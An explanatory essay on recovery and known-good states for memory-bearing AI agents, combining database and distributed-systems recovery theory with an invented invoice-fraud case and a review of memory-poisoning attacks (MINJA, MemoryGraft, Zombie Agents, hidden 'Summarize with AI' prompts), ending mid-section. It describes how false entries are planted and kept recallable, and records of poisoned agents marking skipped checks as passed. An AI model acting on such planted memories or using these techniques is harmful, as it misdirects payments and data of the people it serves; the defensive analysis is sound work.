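# What counts as a known-good state for an agent with memory and side effects

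## What state does an agent have, and what does restoring it mean?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools. The model reads a request, chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, and uses the result to choose the next one. An agent's state is all the stored information that can change what it does next. Some agents discard nearly all of it when a task ends, while others carry notes, permissions and unfinished jobs into the next session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines them by this persistence, so a coding assistant that retains a project's conventions for weeks counts as "always-on" even if nobody opens it for days.

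When a persistent agent goes wrong, its operator can load an earlier copy, as in ordinary computing, but this helps only if there is some reason to trust that copy. The need to undo an agent's work is common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had undone something an agent did, and 42% said that failing agents had cost them revenue. A known-good state is a state that someone has evidence for trusting, and it is not enough for the state to be earlier or to work.

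### How an agent remembers

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it retains nothing between calls. Long-term memory is text that the surrounding software stores and later adds to the model's input. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, keeps its memory in two small files, according to the company's *Persistent Memory*. One holds the agent's own notes (at most 2,200 characters) and the other holds facts about the user (at most 1,375). The software copies both into the model's standing instructions when a session starts and keeps that copy fixed until the session ends, so a note written during one session first affects behaviour in the next. By default, the agent saves notes without asking anyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers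 a larger memory for its hosted agents. Its *Using agent memory* describes a store that holds up to 2,000 text documents, appears in each session as a folder, and can serve many sessions at once.

Small files fit into the instructions whole, but a large collection needs a search index. In *Agentic Memory* (2026), each memory has text, an embedding (a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists) and metadata such as the time and source. The software also computes an embedding for the current query and returns the few memories with the closest embeddings. Hermes adds a full-text search over every past conversation, so a sentence deleted from the notes file can still turn up in the transcript of the session that produced it.

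Managing memory mostly means merging records. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this consolidation, which turns separate short-term records into general knowledge, and describes methods that range from joining two near-duplicates to reorganising a whole store. In a commercial example documented in Anthropic's *Dreams*, a job reads one memory store and up to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, contradicted entries replaced by the latest value, and new insights added. The old store is left unchanged, so a user can compare the two and discard the new one. Ding and colleagues object that the dominant consolidation methods flatten provenance, the record of which inputs a memory, decision or action came from. A merged sentence may rest on one reliable source and one bad one, and nothing in the text distinguishes them.

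An agent also has external effects, which are changes it has made in places that restoring the agent does not restore, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted record in someone else's database. Often nobody can literally undo such an effect, and the only remedy is compensation, a new action that counteracts the earlier one without erasing that it happened, such as a refund or a second email correcting the first. Research on agents has paid little attention to this problem. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, which they treat as a map of the field and not a full census, and found that only 27 offer any rollback mechanism.

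### An invoice agent over twelve days

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that reads invoices, pays suppliers and keeps long-term notes. Every night the company copies the agent's memory and keeps each copy for seven days.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads a PDF from supplier X and stores note M1: "pay supplier X at account B". The note is false. |
| 3 | A consolidation job writes summary S1, which merges M1 with a true fact about X's purchase-order rules. |
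| 4 | The user sets a new approval limit, and the agent stores it as M2. |
| 9 | The agent pays $4,800 to account B and emails a receipt. |
| 10 | The agent tells a purchasing agent about the "new" account. The purchasing agent updates the vendor register and pays $2,100. |
| 12 | The company finds the fraud. |

The attack on day 0 is a case of memory poisoning, in which someone gets harmful content stored in an agent's long-term memory, where it shapes later behaviour. S1, both payments, the receipt and the new entry in the vendor register are descendants of M1, meaning that they derive from it directly or through other items. M2 is a legitimate instruction that came after the attack and does not derive from M1. The purchasing agent is a downstream agent, meaning one that has received information or instructions from the compromised agent. The dwell time, from compromise to discovery, is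 twelve days.

Nothing crashed in those twelve days. Both payments went through, and the summary was a perfectly good summary of what the store contained.

### Where the state sits

The notes are only part of what steers this agent. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) study agents that run on a user's own machine. They count a file as part of an agent's "self-state" if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, its use of tools or what it retains. They sort these files into instructions, memory and configuration, which includes scheduled jobs. Ding and colleagues also include lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials, triggers that make an agent act unprompted, and memory shared by several agents. The inventory below adds the model itself and the outside world.

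| Place | What it holds | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced. Memory features add text around the model and leave these alone. | Unchanged throughout |
| Instructions | Persona, rules of behaviour, guidance on tools | The company's rules for paying invoices |
| Configuration and scheduled jobs | Runtime settings, recurring tasks, triggers | The consolidation job that wrote S1 |
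| Long-term memory | Notes, summaries, search indexes | M1, S1, M2 |
| Workspace files | Documents, code and drafts the agent works on | The supplier's PDF |
| The current run and its processes | The conversation so far, pending steps, programs in mid-execution | Whatever invoice is open on day 12 |
| Credentials | Passwords, access tokens, granted rights | The login for the bank |
| Outside systems | Bank accounts, mailboxes, shared databases | $4,800 gone, a receipt sent, a changed vendor register |
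| Other agents | Their own memory, files and past actions | The purchasing agent's copy of the claim, and its $2,100 payment |

The rows overlap. M2 is written as a note but also works as a permission, because it determines which payments need a human's approval. Wiping only the notes on day 12 therefore also changes what the agent may do.

### Snapshots, rollbacks and the recovery boundary

A snapshot is a stored copy of some part of an agent's state at one moment. A checkpoint is a snapshot from which an interrupted run can resume, so it must include the agent's place in its work as well as its data. A restore point is the snapshot that someone picks for a recovery. Rollback replaces the current state with the state in a snapshot. Reset discards all accumulated state and starts again from the original configuration.

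E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes (isolated cloud machines in which agents run programs), sells starting points for both resets and rollbacks. A reset starts over from a template, a machine built from a fixed recipe, which E2B recommends "when every sandbox should start from an identical, known state". A rollback starts from a snapshot, which captures a live machine, including whatever happened during its run.

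Every snapshot is partial, and the recovery boundary is the line between what a rollback restores and what it leaves as it is. Wu and colleagues give this an exact form. They model an agent system as a set *P* of components that change independently, for instance the main agent, a helper agent, the conversation record and the file system. A checkpoint records the states of some subset *K* of *P*, and *K* is its recovery boundary. Everything beyond the system is the outside world, *W*. After a rollback, the agent resumes from a combination of three parts:

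- the components in *K*, as they were when the software made the checkpoint
- the components outside *K*, which may have kept their current state, restarted, or come back from some other source
- *W*, as it is now

Even a checkpoint of every component, where *K* equals *P*, restores nothing in *W*. The three parts may also date from three different moments, and this mixture can itself cause failures even when every restored byte is correct.

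### Three boundaries in current products

Wu and colleagues examined twelve agent systems that offer checkpoints and found three recurring boundaries: the framework's own records, the workspace files, and the whole machine.

LangGraph and CrewAI, two software libraries for building agents, save framework state. LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of steps and saves a checkpoint after each round of steps, with the messages, intermediate results and list of pending tasks. Resuming from an older checkpoint reruns everything after it, including model calls and tool calls. Each checkpoint belongs to one conversation thread. LangGraph keeps long-term memory outside the graph state, in a store, so that many threads can use it. If the invoice agent kept M1 in such a store, rolling back a thread would leave M1 unchanged. CrewAI's checkpoints include agent memory, along with configuration, knowledge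 sources, task progress and outputs, and a resumed run skips completed tasks. If the invoice agent used CrewAI, restoring any checkpoint made after day 0 would also restore M1. Neither library's checkpoints cover the files the agent has edited or the programs it has started.

Coding agents usually save the workspace instead. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, copies the project's files into a hidden version-control repository after every tool use. The user can then restore the files, the conversation, or both, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. Hermes takes its copy just before the agent writes a file or runs a command that the software recognises as destructive. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, a rollback restores the files the agent changed, keeps any edits the user has made since, and undoes the last turn of the conversation. The feature is off by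 default. When on, it keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips files above 10 MB. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't change running programs, installed software or files outside the project. For Hermes, those outside files normally include its own two memory files, which are in the agent's home folder.

A restore limited to the workspace may not cover everything in it. Anthropic warns that the rewind function of its coding agent, Claude Code, does not track files changed by shell commands, does not restore the edits of most subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), and normally misses changes made outside the session. Rewinding can therefore undo a change the main agent makes with its editing tool, but not the same change made with a shell command.

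E2B's snapshots capture the most state of the three. They save a sandbox's whole file system and its working memory, including running programs, and a developer can start any number of new sandboxes from one snapshot. Taking a snapshot drops live network connections. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a lighter variant that saves only the disk, so the restored machine reboots and loses its running programs. Neither kind captures the state of bank accounts, mailboxes or other agents.

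Products differ in whether a saved state includes memory. CrewAI's checkpoint includes it, LangGraph's does not, Hermes's project rollback normally misses it, and a full sandbox snapshot includes it only if the notes are files on that machine. A snapshot would miss the notes in a design like Anthropic's, where the sandbox mounts a store that lives elsewhere. Anthropic separately saves an immutable version each time a memory changes and keeps it for 30 days (the most recent versions stay longer). There is no restore command, so an operator has to fetch the old text and write it back one memory at a time. "We restored the agent" can therefore mean that M1 is gone, back, or untouched, depending on the product.

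### Mistakes and compromises

The makers of these tools say they built them for recovering from mistakes. Anthropic lists "recovering from mistakes" among the uses of Claude Code's checkpoints and explains it as undoing changes that introduced bugs. Cline's example is an agent that refactored some code and broke something. E2B suggests taking a snapshot before a risky step, such as running untrusted code, and returning to it if the step fails. In each case, someone can see which step went wrong, and the state just before it is fine as far as anyone knows.

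The manuals also use "known good state" in this sense. Cline applies it to any earlier checkpoint the user wants to start over from. Anthropic's developer guide, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, uses the phrase for a file's earlier contents. One of the guide's sample programs stores the latest checkpoint in a variable called `safe_checkpoint` and overwrites it at every new user message, so "safe" here means "from before the current turn". That standard is reasonable for a botched edit, because the failure itself marks the boundary between good and bad states.

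A compromise leaves no such mark, because the agent wrote M1 itself, with its own permissions, during its normal work. Anthropic's memory documentation warns that if an attacker slips text into a store, later sessions read it "as trusted memory". By the time anyone notices, the earlier states are suspect too. Chen and colleagues point out that a recent restore point may still contain the corruption, while restoring an older one may discard legitimate work.

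The invoice company is in a worse position. On day 12 it has seven snapshots, from the nights of days 5 to 11, and all of them contain M1, S1 and M2. The last snapshot without M1 was taken the night before day 0 and was deleted under the seven-day rule on day 6, three days before the first payment. If the company restored the oldest remaining snapshot, the agent would run normally, but it would have no record of paying X on day 9 and would send the next payment to account B. A reset would remove M1 and S1, along with the new approval limit and the true fact about purchase orders. Either way, the $6,900 stays in account B, and the vendor register still lists that account as X's.

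## What do databases and distributed systems guarantee about returning to an earlier state?

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out how a system can return to a trustworthy state after a crash, first for databases, where many programs share one store of data, and then for groups of programs that send each other messages. The guarantees these methods provide are exact but cover less than the invoice company needs on day 12.

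### Transactions

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. In a money transfer, for example, one write lowers the first account's balance and another raises the second's, and a crash between the two must not make the money disappear. A transaction either commits, which makes its effects permanent, or aborts, and the database undoes them. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and then make a binding deal.

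Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, listed four properties that a transaction must have, known by their initials as ACID:

- **Atomicity:** either all of its actions take effect or none does.
- **Consistency:** if it reaches its normal end, the database still obeys its own rules.
- **Isolation:** other transactions running at the same time cannot see its unfinished work.
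- **Durability:** once it has committed, its results survive any later malfunction.

Consistency means that the data satisfy the rules somebody wrote down, not that the data are true. Gray describes these rules as assertions about the values of records and about the permitted changes to those values. A database can enforce a rule that an account number has the right number of digits, but not a rule that the account belongs to supplier X.

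### How ARIES recovers from a crash

A database changes data in working memory and copies the changed pages (fixed-size blocks of data) to disk later, because this is faster. A crash erases the working memory, and the disk may then lack some changes from committed transactions and contain others from transactions that never finished. To correct the disk after a crash, the database keeps a running log of changes on storage that survives the crash.

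*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method that IBM built into its DB2 database and several other systems. The method relies on write-ahead logging. Before a changed page overwrites the old version on disk, the log must already hold what the database would need to undo the change. A transaction counts as complete only once all its log records, including its commit record, are in safe storage. Every log record has a number, and every page carries the number of the last change made to it. From time to time, ARIES also logs a list of unfinished transactions and of pages not yet copied to disk. This list, called a checkpoint, contains no copy of the data.

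Suppose the invoice company keeps supplier details, payments and settings in one such database, and the power fails when three transactions are recent or in progress. T1 has replaced X's real account, A, with account B. T2 is recording the $4,800 payment and has made only the first of its two writes. T3 has set the new approval limit.

| Log number | Log record | What the disk holds when the power fails |
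|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 changes X's account from A to B | Still account A |
| 2 | T1 commits | |
| 3 | T2 lowers the company's balance by $4,800 | The lowered balance |
| 4 | T3 changes the approval limit | Still the old limit |
| 5 | T3 commits | |

When the machine restarts, ARIES makes three passes over the log:

1. **Analysis.** It reads forward from the last checkpoint to the end of the log. This shows that T2 never committed, which pages may be out of date, and where the next pass must begin.
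2. **Redo.** It reads forward again and reapplies every change that the disk lacks, which it can tell by comparing the number on the page with the number of the log record. It changes A to B, sets the new limit, and skips the balance, which is already lowered. This pass includes the changes of unfinished transactions. Mohan and colleagues call it "repeating history", and it brings the database back to the moment of the power cut.
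3. **Undo.** It works backwards and reverses the changes of unfinished transactions, so the $4,800 returns to the balance. It logs each reversal and never undoes one, so a second power cut during recovery cannot make it reverse the same change twice.

After recovery, the balance is right, the new limit applies, and X's account number is B, which is the attacker's. The disk still held the legitimate account number when the power failed, and a correct recovery overwrote it.

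In *The Problem*, the opening chapter of their 1987 textbook on database recovery, Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman say that a database should behave as if it contained all the effects of committed transactions and none of the effects of uncommitted ones. This applies even if a committed transaction was malicious. Haerder and Reuter treat every committed transaction as correct by definition, so one that contained faulty data "can only be removed by countertransactions". Gray compares this to bookkeeping, where an accountant leaves the wrong entry in place and adds another to offset it. Later researchers developed this idea into sagas, which pair each step with a compensating step, and into methods for undoing committed malicious transactions.

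Restoring an old backup does not by itself remove M1. Haerder and Reuter expected a database to crash several times a week and to lose its disk once or twice a year. After losing the disk, the operator loads an archived copy and reapplies every transaction committed since that copy was made. Even if the company had a copy from before day 0, this procedure would bring M1 back. Stopping the replay just before M1 would keep it out, but it would also drop M2, and somebody would have to know when M1 arrived.

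### Cascading aborts

A database can undo a transaction and its effects on other transactions, as long as it acts before any of them commit. Bernstein and colleagues say that one transaction *reads from* another if it reads a value the other wrote. A schedule, or order of events, is *recoverable* if every transaction commits only after the transactions it read from have committed. It is *cascadeless* if transactions read only values written by transactions that have already committed. Every cascadeless schedule is also recoverable.

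In a variant of the same three transactions, T1 aborts after writing account B, perhaps because a check on the account fails. T2 needs X's account number in order to pay. T3 changes the approval limit and reads nothing that T1 wrote.

| Order of events | Type of schedule | What happens when T1 aborts |
|---|---|---|
| T1 writes B. T2 reads B, records the payment and commits. | Not recoverable | The database has promised to keep a payment that rests on a withdrawn value. |
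| T1 writes B. T2 reads B and records the payment, but waits for T1 before committing. | Recoverable, not cascadeless | T2 must abort as well. This is a cascading abort. |
| T1 writes B. T2 waits for T1 to finish before it reads anything. | Cascadeless | T2 reads account A and pays the real supplier. |

T3 does not have to be aborted in any row. In the first row, the database can keep T2 and accept a payment based on a value that has been undone, or it can abort T2 and violate the guarantee that committed transactions are permanent. Bernstein and colleagues write of this choice, "Either way we are doomed." Databases are normally designed to behave as in the last row, because cascading aborts require a record of which transaction read what, and one abort can force any number of others.

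The invoice agent's history met this standard. The agent finished saving M1 on day 0 and read it on day 9, so the payment depended only on completed work. The damage still follows the pattern of a cascading abort, since S1 and both payments depend on M1 while M2 does not. But Haerder and Reuter note that a database system has no control beyond a transaction's boundaries. Gray describes an early proposal by Davies and Bjork to keep the whole chain of dependencies, so that a correction could reach every transaction that had used the wrong value. The expected overhead discouraged most people who looked at the proposal, and Graham Wood showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

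Databases don't record every dependency between transactions. Bernstein and colleagues give the case of a user who reads the output of one transaction on a screen and types something based on it into another. If the first transaction aborts, the second should too, but the database has no record that they are connected. An agent creates the same kind of dependency when it reads an account number in a note from its memory store and enters it in a bank's payment form. The textbook remedy is to withhold output until the transaction commits. This works if the transaction collects all its input first, but not if the program has to show output to get its next input, as an agent does at nearly every tool call.

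### Consistent cuts

When several programs run on different machines, even choosing an earlier state is hard, because they share no clock and cannot all save their states at the same instant. The states they save separately must still be consistent with each other. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives an example in which two processes (running programs) pass a single token back and forth. If the software records the first process while it holds the token, and then records the connection between them while the token is in transit, the combined record shows two tokens, a state the system could never have been in.

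A *cut* divides the history of each process into an earlier part and a later part. The cut is consistent if the earlier parts together include everything that caused the events in them. If they include one process receiving a message, for example, they must also include the other process sending it. In Chandy and Lamport's version of this condition, the number of messages sent along a connection before the sender saves its state must be at least the number received before the receiver saves its state.

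On day 10 the invoice agent told the purchasing agent about account B. Suppose the company has nightly snapshots of both agents.

- **Consistent:** the invoice agent as of the night of day 10, with the purchasing agent as of the night of day 9. The first has sent the message and the second has not received it. The message was on its way, and the recovery software may have to deliver it again.
- **Inconsistent:** the invoice agent as of the night of day 9, with the purchasing agent as it is on day 12. The purchasing agent has acted on a message that, according to the restored invoice agent, nobody has sent.

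Restoring both agents to the night of day 9 would also be consistent, but M1 would still be in the invoice agent's memory. Consistency only requires that the parts fit together, so a consistent state can include a false belief.

Chandy and Lamport obtain a consistent set of snapshots from a running system by using markers, special messages that do not affect the work itself. After saving its state, a process sends a marker along each outgoing connection before any other message. If a process receives a marker and has not yet saved its state, it does so at once. If it has already saved its state, it records as in transit the messages that arrived on that connection after the save and before the marker. The method assumes that messages arrive intact and in order, and that every participant handles markers.

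### The domino effect

Without such coordination, one rollback can force another. Suppose the invoice agent saves its state every midnight and the purchasing agent saves its state every noon. The invoice agent sends the purchasing agent a message every morning and receives one back every afternoon. If the invoice agent returns to its snapshot from the end of day 9, it has not yet sent the message of day 10. The purchasing agent has already received that message, so it must return to its snapshot from noon on day 9. At that point it has not yet sent that afternoon's message, which the invoice agent's snapshot includes as received. The invoice agent must therefore go back another day, and the pattern repeats until one of them runs out of snapshots.

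*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1975) named this danger the domino effect. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) defines it as a single error causing interacting processes to lose all their ability to recover. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes two ways to prevent it. The processes can coordinate their checkpoints, or each can log the unpredictable events it encounters, such as incoming messages, and replay them from an old checkpoint to return to its state just before the crash.

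### The output commit problem

Both methods fail for a participant that cannot return to an earlier state. Elnozahy and colleagues mention a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. They model all such participants as an "outside world process" that never fails or rolls back. Gray illustrates the same limit with Theseus, whose ball of string in the Labyrinth was in effect a log. Following it back undid his entry but not his killing of the Minotaur.

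Before a system sends a message to the outside world, which cannot be rolled back, it must make sure that no later failure can force it back to a state from before the message. This is the output commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues trace to Strom and Yemini (1985). The system can save a checkpoint first, or log enough to reproduce the state from which it sends the message. Either method delays the message. Incoming messages need similar care because the outside world may not repeat them, and a common precaution is to store each one before the program processes it.

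For the invoice agent, this would mean storing the model's response and the payment order's reference number before sending the order to the bank on day 9. If the machine crashed a minute later, the agent would restart with a record of the order and would not issue another.

After a compromise, the same rule protects the wrong state. It ensures that the system can return to the state from which it sent the payment, which on day 12 is the poisoned state. The company wants a state from before the poisoning, but in any such state the agent has not yet paid, while the bank's records show that it has. Strom and Yemini's condition for a correct recovery, as Elnozahy and colleagues quote it, is that the system's internal state be consistent with its observable behaviour before the failure. Simply loading a snapshot from before M1 would violate that condition.

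Some recent research systems delay an agent's actions so that software can check them first. *Cordon* (2026) places actions that affect the outside world in an outbox. Before releasing them, it checks where their data came from, what authority the agent had, and what else is pending. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible effects until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) redefines commit so that an agent's task commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves "all semantic invariants", which are rules about the meaning of the data as well as its form.

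Such checks can catch dishonest work that ACID allows, but somebody has to know what to check for while the payment is pending. On day 9 nobody at the company had a reason to doubt account B. *Cordon*'s origin check might have stopped the payment if the company already had a rule against taking account numbers from incoming documents.

### Assumptions that agents break

Database recovery works because the database controls every way transactions can affect each other. Bernstein and colleagues let transactions exchange messages only if the database stores those messages. The invoice agent deals with a bank, a mailbox and a supplier, none of which will handle Chandy and Lamport's markers or return to an earlier state on request. Wu and colleagues therefore added the outside world, *W*, to Chandy and Lamport's model. Ding and colleagues propose that every external effect link back to the records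 that justified it, so that if someone later finds a bad record, the operator has a limited list of effects to compensate for.

Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failed process stops and loses its working memory, but its saved data remain sound. They explicitly exclude Byzantine failures, in which a process may keep running and do anything, including send false messages. If crashes are the only danger, the latest consistent state is the best to restore because it loses the least work. But a poisoned agent keeps running and saving, so its latest snapshot may contain the most data derived from the attack.

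Randell's work comes closer to the agent's problem because it aims to handle errors caused by design faults left in software, as well as hardware breakdowns. Its "recovery block" runs a piece of a program, tests the result, and returns to the earlier state if the test fails. But a test that checked whether the invoice agent had paid the bill would have passed on day 9.

Recovery from a log relies on replay, which means running earlier steps again. It assumes that a program in the same state, given the same unpredictable events in the same order, will do the same thing. A language model may not, because rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even at the setting meant to remove randomness, as *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A restored agent may therefore repeat a payment under a new reference number, and the bank accepts it as a new order. This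 happened in all ten of the paper's restore trials.

Recording can make replay exact again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions:

- The task, code and starting configuration stay the same.
- The software around the model behaves deterministically.
- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The software returns a recorded answer only after checking that the request matches the original.

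The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the software never calls it during replay. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, tested this on six recorded agent failures with simulated model calls, and the replay was bit-for-bit identical in 20 repetitions.

That kind of replay suits recovery from a crash, but after a poisoning it would reproduce the payment to account B. A repair has to rerun the steps from a corrected state without M1, and the recorded answers are usable only until the first request that the correction changes. *Chronicle* can serve some steps from the record and run the rest live, although Chawla and Koul built it for testing code changes. The model generates new answers in the live steps, so the repaired history may differ from the original in ways unrelated to M1.

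## How does poisoned memory outlast the session that planted it?

In the invoice example, the false note M1 started as a sentence in a supplier's PDF. A language model reads its user's request and the documents it opens as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction or an established fact. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this an indirect prompt injection. In an agent without memory, the influence usually ends with the session, because the software then discards the text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and forward every invoice from then on.

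### The path through memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe memory with two operations. One updates the store after each session, and the other searches it before the next:

- *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)
- *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, and *τ*ₜ is the record of that session, including everything the agent's tools returned. The user's request is *x*ₜ, and *c*ₜ is the stored text that the software retrieves for that request and adds to the model's input. *U* and *ρ* stand for whatever methods a product uses to write to memory and search it.

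Hostile text only has to enter *τ* once. It can then come back as part of *c* in any later session, even when the attacker is gone and the user's request is harmless. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt cannot repair this, because the harm is already in the stored state. If the agent acts on the retrieved text, the record of that action goes into the next update, and the store gains new entries derived from the old one.

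On day 0 the PDF was part of the session record, and the update wrote M1. On day 9, when asked to pay X, the agent retrieved M1 or its summary, S1, and paid account B. An agent that also logs its completed jobs would then store a note that it had paid X at account B. That note would be true, and it would look like a precedent the next time X sent a bill.

### Getting the false entry stored

An early attack, AgentPoison (2024), assumed the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists later attacks that need much less access.

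One of these is MINJA, which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. It targets agents whose users share one memory bank, and the attacker is a regular user who can only send queries. In one test, the agent answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker asks a routine question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up patient B instead. The agent follows the explanation and saves the question and its own reasoning as a past case. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter explanations, until the saved question looks ordinary. When a clinician later asks about A, the agent retrieves these cases as examples and looks up B.

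Dong and colleagues tested this on three agents, which handled medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. For each pairing of a victim with a substitute, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 ordinary ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries left a malicious record in memory, and 76.8% of the later queries about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning.

An attacker who cannot talk to the agent can reach it through a document, as happened to the invoice company. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to make assistants save a false fact about their user by placing hostile text in news articles, legal filings, code and other material that a user might ask an assistant to read. They tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's aim. When the model itself decided what to save and the attacker aimed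 to change how the assistant talks or what it believes, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For aims that involved using tools, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. The surrounding software also mattered, because GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it ran in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

Stricter standing instructions brought the attack's success rate close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Kimi K2.6, a version of the attack adapted to the same defence still succeeded in 64.6% of the cases about conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. On each site 24 of them worked, but the researchers had chosen all 25 from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory.

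Companies already use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a favourable entry in an assistant's memory. The prompts were hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free software for making such buttons is available. Microsoft does not report how many attempts succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

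### Getting it recalled, and keeping it there

A stored entry has no effect until a search returns it. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) exploited some agents' habit of copying whatever worked before. Their data-analysis agent read a project's documentation and ran code in it that built a memory store of 110 supposedly successful past jobs. Of these, 100 were sound and 10 described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed, under the label "validated". For 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were from the unsafe 10. The agent combined results from searches by keyword and by meaning, so an unsafe record had to match in only one of them.

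That figure is for retrieval only, and Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent then took the shortcut. They wrote the requests by hand, and they call the setup close to "white-box" because the attacker knows which files the agent will read.

Some memories drop their oldest text when full, which would normally remove an injection. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) got around this by storing text that sends the agent back to the hostile web page, so the agent reads and saves the text again in each round of work. After three exposures, the text stayed in memory through more than 20 later rounds, while ordinary injections disappeared. They also attacked a searchable store of 3,000 entries by surrounding the hostile text with sentences on many common subjects, so that unrelated requests would retrieve it. The store accumulated about 240 copies, and roughly 23 of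 the top 50 search results were malicious. This took 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the attacker's page, which is far more exposure than a single PDF.

### Weaker results under realistic conditions

Lin and colleagues warn that success rates in this field are not directly comparable because each study counts something different. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark, notes that its rate measures what happens once an attacker has intervened, not how common such attacks are. Pulipaka and colleagues report that poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of sessions where the request was related to the memory and the software had retrieved it. Over the whole path from document to action, the range was 3–66%.

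Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical agent that already had six legitimate memories, two of them about the victim patient. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero, though the test was small, with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. Other studies show similar drops when conditions are less favorable to the attacker.

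| Study | Easier for the attacker | Success | Harder for the attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Empty memory | 62% | Six legitimate memories | 6.67% |
| Sunil and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Empty memory | 53% | Six legitimate memories | 0% |
| Dong and colleagues, one hospital dataset | 25 ordinary queries | 68.9% | 100 ordinary queries | 31.1% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Memory keeps raw history | About 77% | Memory keeps reflections or lessons | About 3–15% |
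| Pulipaka and colleagues, whole path | Later request related to the false memory | 3–74% | Unrelated request | 0–5% |
| Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, share of later tasks | Tasks of one kind, empty memory | 9–46% | Mixed tasks after about 50 harmless conversations | 0–5.3% |

The drops are not universal. On a second hospital dataset and in online shopping, MINJA stayed above 80% even with 100 ordinary queries. A low rate per task can also add up over many tasks. In one of the five memory systems that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the attack affected 5.3% of later tasks but at least one task in 45% of the runs.

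Legitimate memories mostly help by crowding the bad entry out of the search results, but the entry stays in the store. After the 50 harmless conversations, four of the five systems still saved some form of the hostile text in more than 95% of runs. When Sunil and colleagues let their agent retrieve ten memories instead of three, the attack's success rate rose from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% with Llama. Changing a search setting can therefore revive an attack that seemed to have failed.

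A large store of unrelated notes would do little to protect the invoice agent, because M1 is about X and is relevant exactly when X sends a bill. Older records of payments to X's real account might have helped, as the two memories about the victim patient did in the medical test.

After an attack, three properties of a poisoned entry matter more to the operator than the rates: how long it takes to do visible harm, whether other entries were derived from it, and how plausible it looks.

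### Delay

The session that plants a poisoned entry may look normal. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested hostile text tuned to the memory system and found that an agent using a system called A-MEM carried out the attacker's aim in 19% of the sessions where it first read the text, and in 44% of later tasks. In longer runs of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, which keeps a core block of memory in view in every session, the effect held at about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. The attack had no effect on Letta when it started with 50 harmless conversations, so how long an entry remains active depends heavily on what else is stored.

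Every snapshot taken during the delay includes the entry. By day 12, all seven of the invoice company's snapshots did. The attacker did not have to know about the seven-day rule. If a supplier bills once a month, a false note stored just after one payment isn't used until the next, about 30 days later. By then, a company that keeps a week of nightly copies has none from before the attack.

### Derivation

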